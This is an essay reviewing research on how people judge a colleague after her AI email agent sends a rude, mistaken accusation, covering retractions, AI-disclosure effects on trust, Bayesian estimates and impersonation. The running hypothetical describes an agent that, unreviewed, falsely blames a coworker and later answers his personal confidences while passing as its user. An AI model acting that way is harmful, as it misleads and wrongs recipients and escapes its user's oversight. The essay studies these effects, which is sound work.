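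In the first experiment, which had 175 participants, the warned viewers rated the official's guilt at 0.87 on average, and the comparison group rated it at −0.40. Of the 75 warned viewers, 52 agreed that the video was fake, but their average rating was also 0.87. Of those 52, 28 cited what the official said in the video as a reason to think him guilty. A second experiment added viewers who got no warning. They rated his guilt at 2.14 on average, compared with 0.62 for warned viewers and −0.29 for the comparison group, so the warning removed a little over three-fifths of the video's effect.

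*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with 1,250 people in Britain. In a deepfake video, a witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning made viewers less inclined to think the politician guilty, but still more inclined than people who hadn't seen the video.

These results may make people look more irrational than they are. The official was fictional, viewers may have assumed that the video was in the story for a reason, and a fake confession doesn't show that he was innocent. The warnings also came before the videos, whereas Ana's explanation comes after the message. Spearing and colleagues mention one experiment in which the correction came later. It completely removed the influence of a misleading AI-written article when readers also learned that AI systems make errors. This suggests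 that Ana should tell Ben that her agent made a mistake and explain how agents make such mistakes.

### A fact that changes what the message meant

A correction seems to work much better when it gives a piece of evidence a different meaning than when it only cancels that evidence.

Psychologists test whether a correction undoes an impression by measuring implicit evaluations, which are people's automatic good or bad reactions to someone. They measure these with quick computer tasks rather than by asking for an opinion. Implicit evaluations can change more slowly than the opinions people state. *Can We Undo Our First Impressions*, an article on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes an experiment in which participants read that one group had massacred another. The researchers then said that they had mixed up the two groups' names. Participants immediately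 switched which group they said they liked, but their automatic reactions hardly changed.

In *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?*, Mann and Ferguson (2015) reversed automatic reactions as well. Their participants read about Francis West, who broke into his neighbours' houses, did a lot of damage and took precious things from the bedrooms. They disliked him. Some participants then learned that the houses were on fire and the "precious things" were children. Both their stated opinions and their automatic reactions turned positive.

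Learning about the fire changed participants' impressions because it explained the break-ins, not just because rescuing children is admirable. Other participants learned instead that West had once jumped onto subway tracks to save a baby. People in a pilot test had rated that act as equally good, but it only weakened the automatic dislike. Mann and Ferguson (2016), in *How Does Reinterpretation Influence Our First Impressions?*, add that participants had to be able and willing to think through how the new fact changed the old ones.

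"My agent sent it" could work for Ben in the same way as the fire. Without it, Ana's character is his only explanation for the hostile message. Research on continued influence suggests that people are reluctant to give up an explanation when that would leave a gap in the story, and that a replacement helps them do so. For instance, readers who learn that arson caused the warehouse fire stop blaming the flammable materials. Ana can give Ben a replacement by telling him that the agent saw his name next to the deadline in the project plan and assumed that the delay was his. He can then attribute the message to a program's misreading of a document rather than to her judgement of him. If she instead buys him lunch without explaining the message, the lunch is more like the rescue on the subway tracks.

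Experiments with AI labels have had similar results. Khadpe and colleagues found that people treat a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. The same reinterpretation can also weaken the effect of a kind message. Some readers in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found a warm text less heartfelt once they knew AI had helped write it.

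Ana's explanation is weaker than the fire in one respect, because it can show at best that the insult was an accident, while the fire showed that West's apparent crime was a rescue. Ben won't admire Ana for an accident. But he had a good opinion of her before the message and can return to it, whereas nobody had a good opinion of West to begin with.

Reinterpreting an act may not change every reaction to it. *Reinterpreting Negative Behaviors* (Korkmaz and Ferguson, 2022) reports two experiments in which people came to feel positively about someone who had done harm to save somebody, but still automatically associated that person with threat. Ben might forgive Ana entirely and still tense up for a while when he sees her name in his inbox.

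### When the explanation fails

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective after a delay, and John's retraction came only six statements after the accusation. Corrections also work less well on people who have thought of their own reasons for believing the false claim. If Ana doesn't notice the message for two weeks, Ben has time to think of such reasons and to read her other emails in light of it. But corrections are more effective when they come from the source of the false information, which helps Ana because Ben believed she was the source.

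He may also doubt her. *The Long-Term Effects of New Evidence on Implicit Impressions of Other People* names believability as one of two properties that allow new evidence to change automatic impressions quickly. The other is diagnosticity. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 70% chance that Ana is telling the truth. If she is, he is 90% sure that she is considerate. If she isn't, he is at most 47% sure, because she has now added a lie to the insult. His overall confidence is therefore at most:

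(0.70 × 0.90) + (0.30 × 0.47) ≈ 77%

Some doubt is reasonable when people blame an agent for a message they regret, because they have an obvious motive to do so. Dismissing a genuine but embarrassing video as a deepfake is a similar tactic, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Clark and Lewandowsky found some evidence that it can work. In their second experiment, viewers of a genuine video who read that it was a deepfake were more likely to think it fake than viewers who got only a general warning about deepfakes. In their third experiment, the false warning had no clear effect.

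The hardest case is when Ben believes that the agent wrote the message but suspects that Ana agrees with it. The agent works from her files and instructions, so he might wonder whether she had complained about him in them. "I didn't write that" doesn't answer this suspicion. Jones and Harris's readers were in a similar position, since a student assigned to defend Castro may also admire him. To address his suspicion, Ana would have to tell Ben that she actually thinks the client caused the delay.

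### False impressions that nobody corrects

Ana can correct the message to Ben because it is obviously wrong. But AI-written text can also give a false impression of a person without containing anything they would want to take back.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues measured this on a large scale in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, which first appeared in April 2026. They asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their views on political issues. For each issue, Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek also wrote a paragraph, based on the person's own paragraph, a few bullet points or just a numerical rating of how much the person agreed. Participants could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own.

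Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 measures, without knowing that AI was involved. The AI versions changed the ratings on all 29. On 100-point scales, writers seemed 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 4.5 points friendlier. They also seemed less angry, better educated and richer. Most writers said they would not want AI to make them look more extreme, but in a follow-up study, a warning that it tends to do so did not reliably change how often writers edited the text or preferred it.

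The distortion was greatest when the AI had the least information. It averaged 10.5 points when the AI saw only a numerical rating and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph. An agent turning "chase him about the report" into an email is closer to the first situation, so it may well supply much of the personality in the email itself.

These false impressions made readers trust the writers more. In June 2026 Röttger and colleagues had 802 new readers play a trust game with the writers. Out of 20p, readers passed 1.56p more to writers whose paragraphs an AI had written. The difference was 2.49p where the AI had changed the impression of the writer most and 0.58p where it had changed it least.

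The paragraphs were about politics and the readers were strangers, so a colleague who has met the user should be harder to mislead. Still, an agent that writes someone's routine emails could gradually make that person seem warmer and more confident than they are, and neither they nor their recipients would have much reason to object. Ana's excuse that an agent wrote the rude email may also make Ben wonder which of the polite ones it wrote. If he can't tell, he has reason to give all her recent emails less weight, including those that would have counted in her favour.

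## Does learning that an AI sent the message soften the harm?

Ana tells Ben that the agent chose the words and that she never saw them. Recipients often learn much less. They might only see a note under an email that AI helped write it, or hear from a colleague that Ana has an agent connected to her inbox. Even this could help her, because a rude message is weaker evidence about a person if a machine may have chosen the words. It could also count against her, since many people dislike getting messages from machines. Most of the evidence for a milder reaction comes from research on AI-mediated communication, in which an AI system changes, suggests or writes the messages people send each other.

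### Weaker evidence or bad evidence

By 2025, several studies had found that people think less of someone who used AI to write a greeting, a thank-you note or an apology. Khadpe and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Readers may take the use of AI as a sign that the sender is cold and calculating, or they may treat the message as weaker evidence of warmth because they can't tell how strongly the sender feels what it expresses.

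Only unkind messages can show which explanation is right, because both explanations predict that an AI label on a kind message will lower opinions of the sender. If using AI is itself a sign of coldness, the label should make someone who blames a friend look even worse. If the label only weakens the message as evidence about the sender, it shouldn't make the blamer look worse and might make them look better.

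In the first of two studies, 119 people in the United States imagined that they and a friend called John belonged to a group that organised neighbourhood events. One of them had planned a fair with the other's help, and a community meeting had harshly criticised the plan, particularly the helper's parts. Participants then read a text from John, who apologised for his suggestions if he had been the helper. If the participant had been the helper, John wrote that he was upset, had trusted their suggestions and was now worried. Half the participants also saw a line under the text disclosing that AI had helped to write parts of it.

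Participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to communicate as John did. From the two ratings Khadpe and colleagues calculated a signal-validity score, the same measure that Skowronski and Carlston had applied to theft:

signal validity for warmth = rating for a warm person ÷ (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person)

For example, ratings of 6 for the warm person and 2 for the cold one give a score of 6 ÷ (6 + 2), or 0.75. A score below 0.5 means the cold person received the higher rating.

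The apology averaged 0.75 and the blaming message 0.39 without an AI label, but both averaged 0.50 with one. So on average, people who knew about the AI thought neither message revealed anything about John's warmth.

The second study had 280 participants. It added a message in which John thanked the participant and one in which he boasted. Participants rated John himself on a scale from 1 to 7.

| John's message | Warmth without an AI label | Warmth with an AI label |
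|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label lowered John's rating by about a point when he gave thanks or apologised, but not when he boasted or blamed. Without the label, John seemed 1.75 points warmer when he apologised than when he blamed, but the label reduced that gap to about half a point. This fits the second explanation, that readers drew weaker conclusions from every message, kind or unkind.

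### How much relief the label gives

Khadpe and colleagues' tests don't establish their conclusion that AI assistance makes someone who blames a friend seem less cold. The rises from 0.39 to 0.50 in the first study (p = 0.21) and from 4.08 to 4.22 in the second (p = 0.57) were not statistically significant. With only about 35 people in each group, the second study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. Based on its figures, the label's true effect when John blames a friend could plausibly be anything from a loss of a third of a point to a gain of two-thirds.

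The firmer result is the contrast between kind and unkind messages, which was significant in both studies. The usual penalty for using AI was missing when the message was unkind. This does not show that the AI label would make Ben think better of Ana.

The relief could be greater for a worse message. John's text was mild, and he had some grounds for it because the meeting had criticised the parts that the participant worked on. It scored 0.39, which is already close to uninformative, so a label could do little to make it seem less cold. With the figures from Ben's original calculation, the message from Ana's account would score 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.50), or 0.09. That message also contains a false accusation, which a machine's mistake would explain better than it explains John's disappointment. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a message that harsh.

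Even if the AI label softened the harm, it lowered ratings of John's competence from 4.70 to 4.09, averaged over the four messages. Khadpe and colleagues asked the 139 people who saw a label why they thought he had used AI, and counted 145 reasons in their answers. About half, 73, were that he needed help finding the right words. Another 30 concerned the sensitive topic, 22 a lack of time and 11 laziness. Only 9 suggested that he had little regard for the participant.

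These answers help explain why the label did not make John look unkind. But they describe someone who means what he writes and struggles to phrase it. If Ben pictures Ana this way, he will think she wanted to rebuke him and had an AI word the message. A vague label such as "written with the help of AI" encourages him to think this, and it would help her much less than the truth would.

### The moral crumple zone

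Khadpe and colleagues thought their result might explain an older finding, which takes its name from Madeleine Clare Elish's theory of the "moral crumple zone." Elish, a researcher, used the phrase for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. She borrowed the term from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

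Elish cites the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators took almost all the blame, although the plant had known filter problems and its controls didn't clearly show what was happening. Elish also cites the crash of Air France Flight 447. The plane's speed sensors had failed, and imprecise warnings hindered the crew's attempts to recover, but the official account attributed the crash largely to human error.

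Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, reversed the term's original meaning by arguing that in everyday messaging an AI can absorb blame that would otherwise fall on a person.

The participants were students at an American university, who used their phones to chat with a stranger, a confederate who secretly worked for the researchers. Some students used WhatsApp, and others used Google Allo, a since-withdrawn messaging app that suggested short "smart replies" they could send with one tap. After some small talk, each pair had ten minutes to agree which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. The confederate followed an agreeable script in half the conversations, and in the other half kept objecting, with lines such as "What were you thinking?", and made agreement impossible.

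After a failed conversation, students on WhatsApp assigned 83.5% of the responsibility for the outcome to their partner, and those on Allo assigned 64.0%. Trust in the partner averaged 1.92 on WhatsApp and 3.04 on Allo. The partner, a confederate, had used no smart replies, so the AI contributed nothing to the behaviour that ruined the conversation. If students on Allo blamed their partner less because of the AI, people may excuse someone merely because an AI was available.

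The design leaves room for doubt about that. Only the Allo users could assign a share to the AI, while the WhatsApp users had to split everything between themselves and their partner. A third option will attract some answers whatever people think of AI. Since the shares had to add up to 100%, the AI must have received about 16% on average, which accounts for most of the difference between the apps. Much of that share came from a few students, because the average fell to 7.5% when Hohenstein and Jung excluded the most extreme answers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examines the same issue by comparing how mock jurors allocate fault when the AI is an option and when it isn't.

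The trust scores don't depend on that third option, but most of the extra trust they show probably had nothing to do with blame. Students on Allo also trusted their partner more after successful conversations, when there was nothing to blame anyone for. The gain was 0.96 (5.76 versus 4.80), compared with 1.12 after unsuccessful ones. Hohenstein and Jung suggest that the smart replies, which tended to be cheerful, may have put the students in a trusting frame of mind, but people who get an email from Ana's agent don't see any such suggestions.

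In Elish's sense of the term, Ana is the crumple zone and takes the blame, because she is the person nearest to a machine that failed. In Hohenstein and Jung's sense, the agent is the crumple zone and shields her from blame. Studies of more independent AI systems have found both patterns. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people hold a human more responsible when the human's teammate is an AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), however, people blamed an AI more than the user when it had carried out the user's harmless request by harmful means.

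### Bad news from a machine

Research on customers supports the idea that people react less strongly to both good and bad treatment when it comes from an AI. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, found that people respond better to a disappointing offer from an AI than from a human, but better to an unexpectedly good offer from a human. For example, a customer is more likely to accept a fare home that is three times the fare out if the offer comes from an algorithm rather than a human.

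Garvey and colleagues attribute this to the intentions people perceive. People don't usually think of a machine as selfish or kind, so they neither resent its bad offers nor feel grateful for its good ones. But when the AI seemed more human, people saw stronger intentions behind what it did.

That last finding matters for an agent that writes as Ana, because it seems about as human as an agent can. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) report a similar limit in *When Algorithms Fail*. Consumers forgive a brand more readily for an algorithm's error than for a person's, but less so if the algorithm has human features, uses machine learning, or does work that is subjective or involves interacting with people. An agent that handles someone's correspondence has all of these traits. Leniency towards a pricing algorithm may therefore be a poor guide to how Ben will react.

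Those customers were dealing with a company, whereas *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested how people treat an individual who hands a task to a machine. At a German university, 149 people solved logic puzzles, then each decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. For some, the delegate was a fellow participant; for others, it was a program that made mistakes as often as the participants did. Everyone also stated how much, up to €4, they would add to or take from the pay of the person who had decided for them, depending on who did the work and whether it succeeded.

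After a failure, people who had relied on their own work received an average bonus of €0.85, and people who had delegated to the machine received €1.30. Delegating to another person brought no significant leniency, with bonuses of €0.73 and €0.83. The 44-cent difference for the machine was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), but it is some evidence that people will go easier on Ana when her agent fails than when she does. However, Feier and colleagues' participants knew that the program was as reliable as a person. Ben doesn't know how reliable Ana's agent is, and he may think she should have checked.

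A much larger experiment did not find this leniency. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play games for money, in some of which ChatGPT made the decisions for a real participant. 74% of people chose to trust the other player when that player made their own decisions, compared with 62% when ChatGPT decided for them. In a game where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the proposal, people were also very slightly harder to satisfy when the offer came from ChatGPT, whereas Garvey and colleagues' results would suggest they'd be easier to satisfy.

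One possible reason is that in these games a particular person kept the money that ChatGPT held back. People may stop excusing a machine when they can see who benefits. If Ben suspects Ana was glad to have someone else to blame for the missed deadline, he might be just as unforgiving.

### Ben's calculation with an agent in it

Bayes' rule shows how much the mere possibility that an agent wrote the message should help Ana. In the original calculation, Ben began 90% sure that she was considerate, and his confidence fell to 47% after he read the message, which he assumed she had written. Suppose he now learns that an agent sometimes writes from her account, but he hasn't yet heard from her about this message. Before considering its tone, he thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent alone chose the words. He also thinks that an agent would write such a message 10% of the time in this situation,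 whatever its user is like.

The message could now reach him in two ways. If Ana is considerate, its probability is:

(0.5 × 0.05) + (0.5 × 0.10) = 0.075

If she is inconsiderate, its probability is:

(0.5 × 0.50) + (0.5 × 0.10) = 0.30

His confidence that she is considerate becomes:

(0.90 × 0.075) ÷ (0.90 × 0.075 + 0.10 × 0.30) = 0.0675 ÷ 0.0975 ≈ 69%

So learning that an agent sent the message roughly halves the harm to Ana. Ben used to think the message was ten times as likely to come from an inconsiderate person as from a considerate one, and now he thinks it is only four times as likely. The message's signal-validity score rises from 0.09 to 0.20, the kind of change Khadpe and colleagues were looking for.

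The benefit depends on how often agents write rude messages. If Ben thinks they do so 30% of the time in such a situation, his confidence falls only to 80%. If he thinks they do so 2% of the time, it falls to 55%, because the rudeness probably came from Ana. Blaming the agent therefore becomes less convincing as agents become more polite.

The calculation also assumes that the agent's manners are unrelated to Ana's, which may be wrong because an agent can pick up its tone from a user's instructions and old emails. If an agent sends such messages 5% of the time for a considerate user and 20% for an inconsiderate one, Ben's confidence drops to 56%, and most of the benefit is lost.

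Even on the original assumptions, Ana will regain Ben's trust more slowly, because he now also doubts that she wrote her polite emails. If the agent is polite 90% of the time for any user, a polite email is only about 1.3 times as likely to come from a considerate person as from an inconsiderate one, compared with 1.9 times when he assumed that she wrote everything. Ben now needs five polite emails to go from 69% to 90% confidence that she is considerate. Without the agent, he needed only four to go from 47% to 90%.

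### When the offence comes first

People in all of these experiments knew about the AI when they judged anyone, but recipients of an agent's messages usually don't know about it. Jiaqi Zhu and a colleague at the University of Michigan showed AI-written personal messages, such as an emailed apology, to more than 1,300 Americans. Most of those who weren't told the source never considered that AI might have written the messages, even if they used AI for their own writing. So Ben will probably be angry with Ana before he finds out about the agent.

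Whether people learn about the AI before or after they judge the sender could matter a good deal. Someone who sees an AI label under a message can hold back from judging the sender, but Ben has to withdraw his judgement, which people often do incompletely. On the other hand, the news could remove Ben's grievance, while the participants who read John's labelled text had not had time to form one.

No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have tested how people react when they read an offensive message and then learn that an AI sent it. The nearest is *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, in which 261 people in Japan rated the author of a text, learned that AI had supposedly written or edited a certain percentage of it, and then rated the author again. Ratings generally fell, and they fell further when the percentage was higher. But the texts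 included thank-you letters, encyclopedia entries and a note to a friend in hospital, and none of them was rude or blamed the reader. With a kind letter, ratings would be expected to fall whether AI use makes the letter weaker evidence of the author's character or itself counts against the author. Only a test with an unkind letter could show whether learning later that an AI was involved ever raises someone's opinion of the author.

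Research on agents that send messages on their own has mostly studied the people who use them. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), for instance, examines students' trust in an agent that can send emails and their regrets about delegating to it, but does not cover the people who receive the emails.

The existing experiments also don't test Ana's kind of fault. John used AI to help write a text, but he sent it himself and so stood behind its contents. Ana had less to do with the words than John did, which should help her, but she let a machine send them unread. To find out which matters more, researchers could have people rate a colleague after a rude message and again after learning that an agent had sent it without the colleague seeing it. Another group could learn instead that a human assistant had sent it. If both groups forgave the colleague equally, the relief would come from having any credible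 excuse, rather than from the AI's involvement in particular.

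## When does learning that an AI sent the message make things worse?

Ben may accept that Ana never wrote the rebuke and still think less of her once he knows about the agent. He could feel deceived, because some of the messages he thought were from Ana came from software. He could decide that she doesn't care enough about her colleagues to write to them herself. He could also start to doubt that she wrote older messages, including the kind note he got from her last year when his mother died.

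He would trust her integrity less if he felt deceived, and her benevolence less if he saw a lack of care. If he doubted the old messages, he would also lose some of his evidence for both.

### The cost of admitting it

The largest body of evidence that disclosing AI use reduces trust comes from Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In every experiment, participants placed less trust in people or firms that disclosed using AI.

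*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), the university's report, describes moderate losses of trust. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its work. Ana can't say that a human reviewed the message to Ben, because nobody did.

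Delegation alone doesn't explain the loss of trust. Glessmer (2025), who writes about university teaching, notes that students trusted the professor less for using AI than for using a human teaching assistant. Doubts about the quality of AI don't fully explain it either, because people trusted an AI that did a task alone more than a person who used AI for the same task.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to AI use seeming less legitimate, meaning less proper for someone in that role. People still expect human effort in writing and thinking, and a disclosure draws their attention to the missing effort.

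In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann looked at what people find improper. They asked 94 participants to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Participants who were told that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him less, with an average rating of 2.38 compared with 2.81 among the others, a gap of nearly half a standard deviation.

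Participants who knew about ChatGPT also thought the director's working practices were less typical, and that he was less committed to his job and less authentic. Those who thought him less committed or less authentic tended to trust him less, but how typical they thought his practices were had almost no separate link to trust. This suggests that people see the use of AI as a lack of care. But Schilke and Reimann measured these opinions rather than changing them one at a time, so some participants may have called the director uncommitted because they already distrusted him.

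The AI label lowered trust even though a dismissal letter is a very unwelcome message. In Khadpe and colleagues' experiments, the label had carried no clear penalty when John blamed a friend. One difference is that the director had plainly made the decision to dismiss the man himself. Using ChatGPT therefore gave the director no excuse for the decision, and it made him look as if he couldn't be bothered to explain it. Ana is better placed than the director because the agent both made the accusation and worded it.

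People also differ in how much they mind. Schilke and Reimann asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who had begun using ChatGPT to screen job applicants, and 54 had no concerns about whether this was appropriate.

### Disclosure and exposure

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell most when someone else revealed a person's use of AI, more than when the person disclosed it, and Schilke called being exposed "the worst possible outcome" for trust. Exposure probably does more damage because people distrust the person for hiding the AI as well as for using it. This fits the trust games described earlier, in which players forgave selfishness more easily than lies.

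Schilke and Reimann conclude that being upfront "may ultimately be a better policy". That depends on how likely exposure is. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, staying silent does more harm on average only when the chance of exposure is above 50%.

For a single cover letter the chance may be low, but an agent sends messages all the time. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of giving the agent away. After 70 messages, the chance that at least one has done so is:

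1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 51%

These figures are invented and rest on the assumption that disclosure reduces trust only once. But they show why someone who could safely keep quiet about one AI-written letter might not be able to do the same with an agent for long.

Ana's admission falls somewhere between disclosure and exposure. She told Ben about the agent herself, but only once she needed an excuse, whereas a professor who mentions using AI for grading has nothing to excuse. Ben may give her credit for honesty, or he may conclude that she would never have told him if the agent had worked properly. That conclusion would be hard to avoid if he had first heard about the agent from a teammate.

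### Effort in personal messages

*Will AI Console Me when I Lose my Pet?* (Liu, Mittal and colleagues, 2022) tested how people react to AI in emails that call for more or less feeling. Each of the 147 participants read 12 emails. The researchers had written all the emails themselves, but told some participants that the sender had used a smart auto-complete system and others that an AI had written the emails on the sender's behalf. Participants answered questions about the sender's ability, benevolence and integrity, which gave a trust score from 1 to 5.

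| Email | Sender wrote it | Sender had AI help | AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a product | 3.40 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Party invitation | 3.93 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Condolences for a dead pet | 4.59 | 4.42 | 4.18 |

Trust fell as the AI's supposed role grew, and it fell most for condolences, by 0.41 points. The overall size of the effect is less certain, because Liu, Mittal and colleagues report that average trust fell from 4.02 to 3.51, but the scores in the table imply a fall of only about 0.3.

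The researchers were surprised that people trusted AI-written condolences more than an AI-written question about a product. That comparison means little, because participants judged whether the sender really cared in the first case and whether the customer would buy in the second. The fall in trust within each row is better evidence, because the participants were answering the same question.

Interviews with ten students suggest that the scores may understate how people would feel in real life. Most paid little attention to the label while rating the emails, and one forgot about it because the messages seemed so natural. But all ten thought it would be inappropriate to have an AI write something as personal as condolences. One imagined taking a sentence to heart and later learning that the sender hadn't written it.

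Colleagues seem to react similarly to warm messages at work. PsyPost describes a survey in which 1,158 American professionals read about an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. Managers who used AI to write such emails came across as less sincere, caring and confident.

### Experiments that found little or no harm

*Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) found almost no penalty in two trust-game experiments with 1,637 people. Each reader received a short message from another player and decided how many of 10 points, worth 10 cents each, to send that player. Half the writers had an AI tool that suggested text as they typed.

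In the first experiment, 602 readers saw one message each. Knowing that the writer had the AI tool did not significantly change how many points they sent, how much they said they trusted the writer, or how competent, benevolent and honest they thought the writer was. The trust ratings were 37 times more likely if disclosure had no effect than if it had one. The points sent were only 4 times more likely, so they are weaker evidence that disclosure had no effect.

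In the second experiment, 493 readers each saw eight messages. They sent slightly more points to people who had written without AI, but disclosing AI use made no difference. Writers who used AI spent less time on their messages, so they earned more trust per minute of writing.

Readers of LinkedIn posts didn't penalise AI either, mainly because they didn't notice it. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two AI models produce various rewrites of six real posts from before 2020. They showed 214 people an unlabelled mix of originals and rewrites. The rewrites scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

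The researchers then asked participants whether a person had written each post without AI. Participants were right 49% of the time, wrong 38% of the time and undecided otherwise. They recognised only 43% of the rewritten posts. Telling the AI models not to sound like AI didn't make the posts harder to spot, as readers caught them slightly more often than posts the models had simply refined.

The LinkedIn result is compatible with Schilke and Reimann's. It shows that AI-assisted writing doesn't necessarily reduce trust when readers don't know about it, whereas Schilke and Reimann studied what happens when people find out. Participants who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI trusted the rewritten ones less, though the link was weak.

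### Why the results differ

The readers in Purcell and colleagues' study knew about the AI, so its result is harder to reconcile with Schilke and Reimann's. People may say they distrust AI users but not act on it when money is at stake, which could explain part of the difference but not all of it. Purcell and colleagues found no penalty even when they asked readers how much they trusted the writer. And in Dvorak and colleagues' games, which also used real money, people trusted a player less when ChatGPT made that player's decisions.

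What the AI did may matter more. In Purcell and colleagues' study, the writers used AI to word their messages but decided for themselves how much to give back. In Dvorak and colleagues' games, the AI made that decision. An agent that chooses whom to write to and what to accuse them of is closer to the AI in those games.

Expectations probably matter too. In Purcell and colleagues' first experiment, even readers in the "non-disclosed" group knew that the writer might have had an AI tool, so disclosure wouldn't have surprised anyone much. The other readers learned only that the tool was available, not how much of the message it had written. Schilke and Reimann expect the penalty to shrink as AI use becomes normal.

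It might also have helped that people learned about the AI from the rules of the game rather than from the writer. Purcell and colleagues suggest that people may find AI use more legitimate when it is mandatory. But *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, a notice from the journal that published the 13 experiments, reports that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

Familiarity between sender and recipient can't explain the disagreement, since both teams mostly studied strangers, but it could change the result for friends. Purcell and colleagues measured trust based on reasons but not trust based on emotional closeness. They warn that AI might harm the second kind even if it doesn't harm the first.

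The most plausible reading is that people penalise AI use when they think they were owed the person's own effort. Students expect that effort from a professor who grades them, and friends expect it from someone offering condolences. People don't expect a stranger to put much effort into a short note asking for points in a game. By this standard, Ana could safely let an agent send the agenda for a meeting. Letting it send a rebuke would be riskier, even at work, because people expect a colleague to raise a complaint in person.

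The evidence has gaps. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that the main experiments on disclosure used American, Dutch and British participants, and that the effect of disclosure in advertising was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

### Doubts about older messages

No study seems to have directly tested whether people reconsider old messages after discovering that an AI agent sent them. The nearest evidence comes from people who believed that AI had written some of what they were reading. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments on Airbnb profiles, in which hosts introduce themselves to possible guests. Participants distrusted hosts whose profiles they believed an AI had written, but only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. The paper calls this the Replicant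 Effect. People had written all the profiles, so the hosts had done nothing to deserve the distrust.

Ben's inbox is now such a mixture, so he may wrongly suspect that AI wrote emails Ana wrote herself. In the LinkedIn study, readers thought AI had altered 22% of the posts that people had written entirely themselves.

Later results only partly support the Replicant Effect. Jakesch and two colleagues found in 2026 that AI retouching, false backgrounds and avatars made people trust speakers in videos less, and the loss was greatest when viewers also saw unaltered videos. But in Purcell and colleagues' second experiment, readers saw four AI-assisted messages and four unassisted ones, and labelling them made no difference.

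Not knowing whether a person or an AI wrote a message may itself reduce trust. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with expertise in machine learning to judge summaries of research papers. Those who knew whether a person or an AI had written each summary trusted the summaries more than those who had to guess. Research summaries are impersonal, so disclosure might not help with a letter of condolence. Still, if Ana told Ben which messages the agent had sent, he would have less reason to doubt the rest.

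Bayes' rule separates two ways doubt about the condolence note could lower Ben's opinion of Ana. Suppose that before he got the note, he was 75% sure she was considerate. If considerate colleagues are three times as likely as inconsiderate ones to send such a note, it raised his odds from 3:1 to 9:1, or 90%.

Now suppose he learns that the agent sends condolences whenever someone in the office loses a relative. If considerate and inconsiderate people are equally likely to set up an agent to do this, the note is no longer evidence that she is considerate, so he goes back to 75%. He thinks no worse of her than he did before the note.

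If Ben thinks an inconsiderate person is three times as likely as a considerate one to leave condolences to a machine, his odds that Ana is considerate fall further, from 3 to 1 down to even, or 50%. The percentages are invented, but the same discovery can lower his estimate by 15 points or by 40, depending on whether he regards the delegation as neutral or callous.

### Impersonation

Even if its message is flawless, an agent can wrong the recipient by letting them believe they are in touch with a person.

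Suppose the agent did write a good condolence note. Ben was touched and replied at length about his mother's last weeks. The agent sent a warm answer, and Ana never saw any of it. Every sentence may have matched what she would have felt. But Ben told a machine something he meant only for a friend, and he now believes that Ana knows about it. If she asks him next month how his mother is, the kindness of the emails will make it more painful to discover that she never read them.

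One could object that Ben got real comfort and would have lost nothing if he had never found out. One student interviewed by Liu, Mittal and colleagues came close to this view. The student would think "this is a good email" on receiving it, but would not be happy to learn that an AI had written it. People also accept words written by someone else in other settings. Everyone knows that the sender of a greeting card didn't write the printed verse, and that politicians have speechwriters.

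Those customs work because recipients know about them. Ben didn't know. If he had, he would probably have replied differently or not at all. He lost the chance to choose whom to confide in, whether or not he ever finds out.

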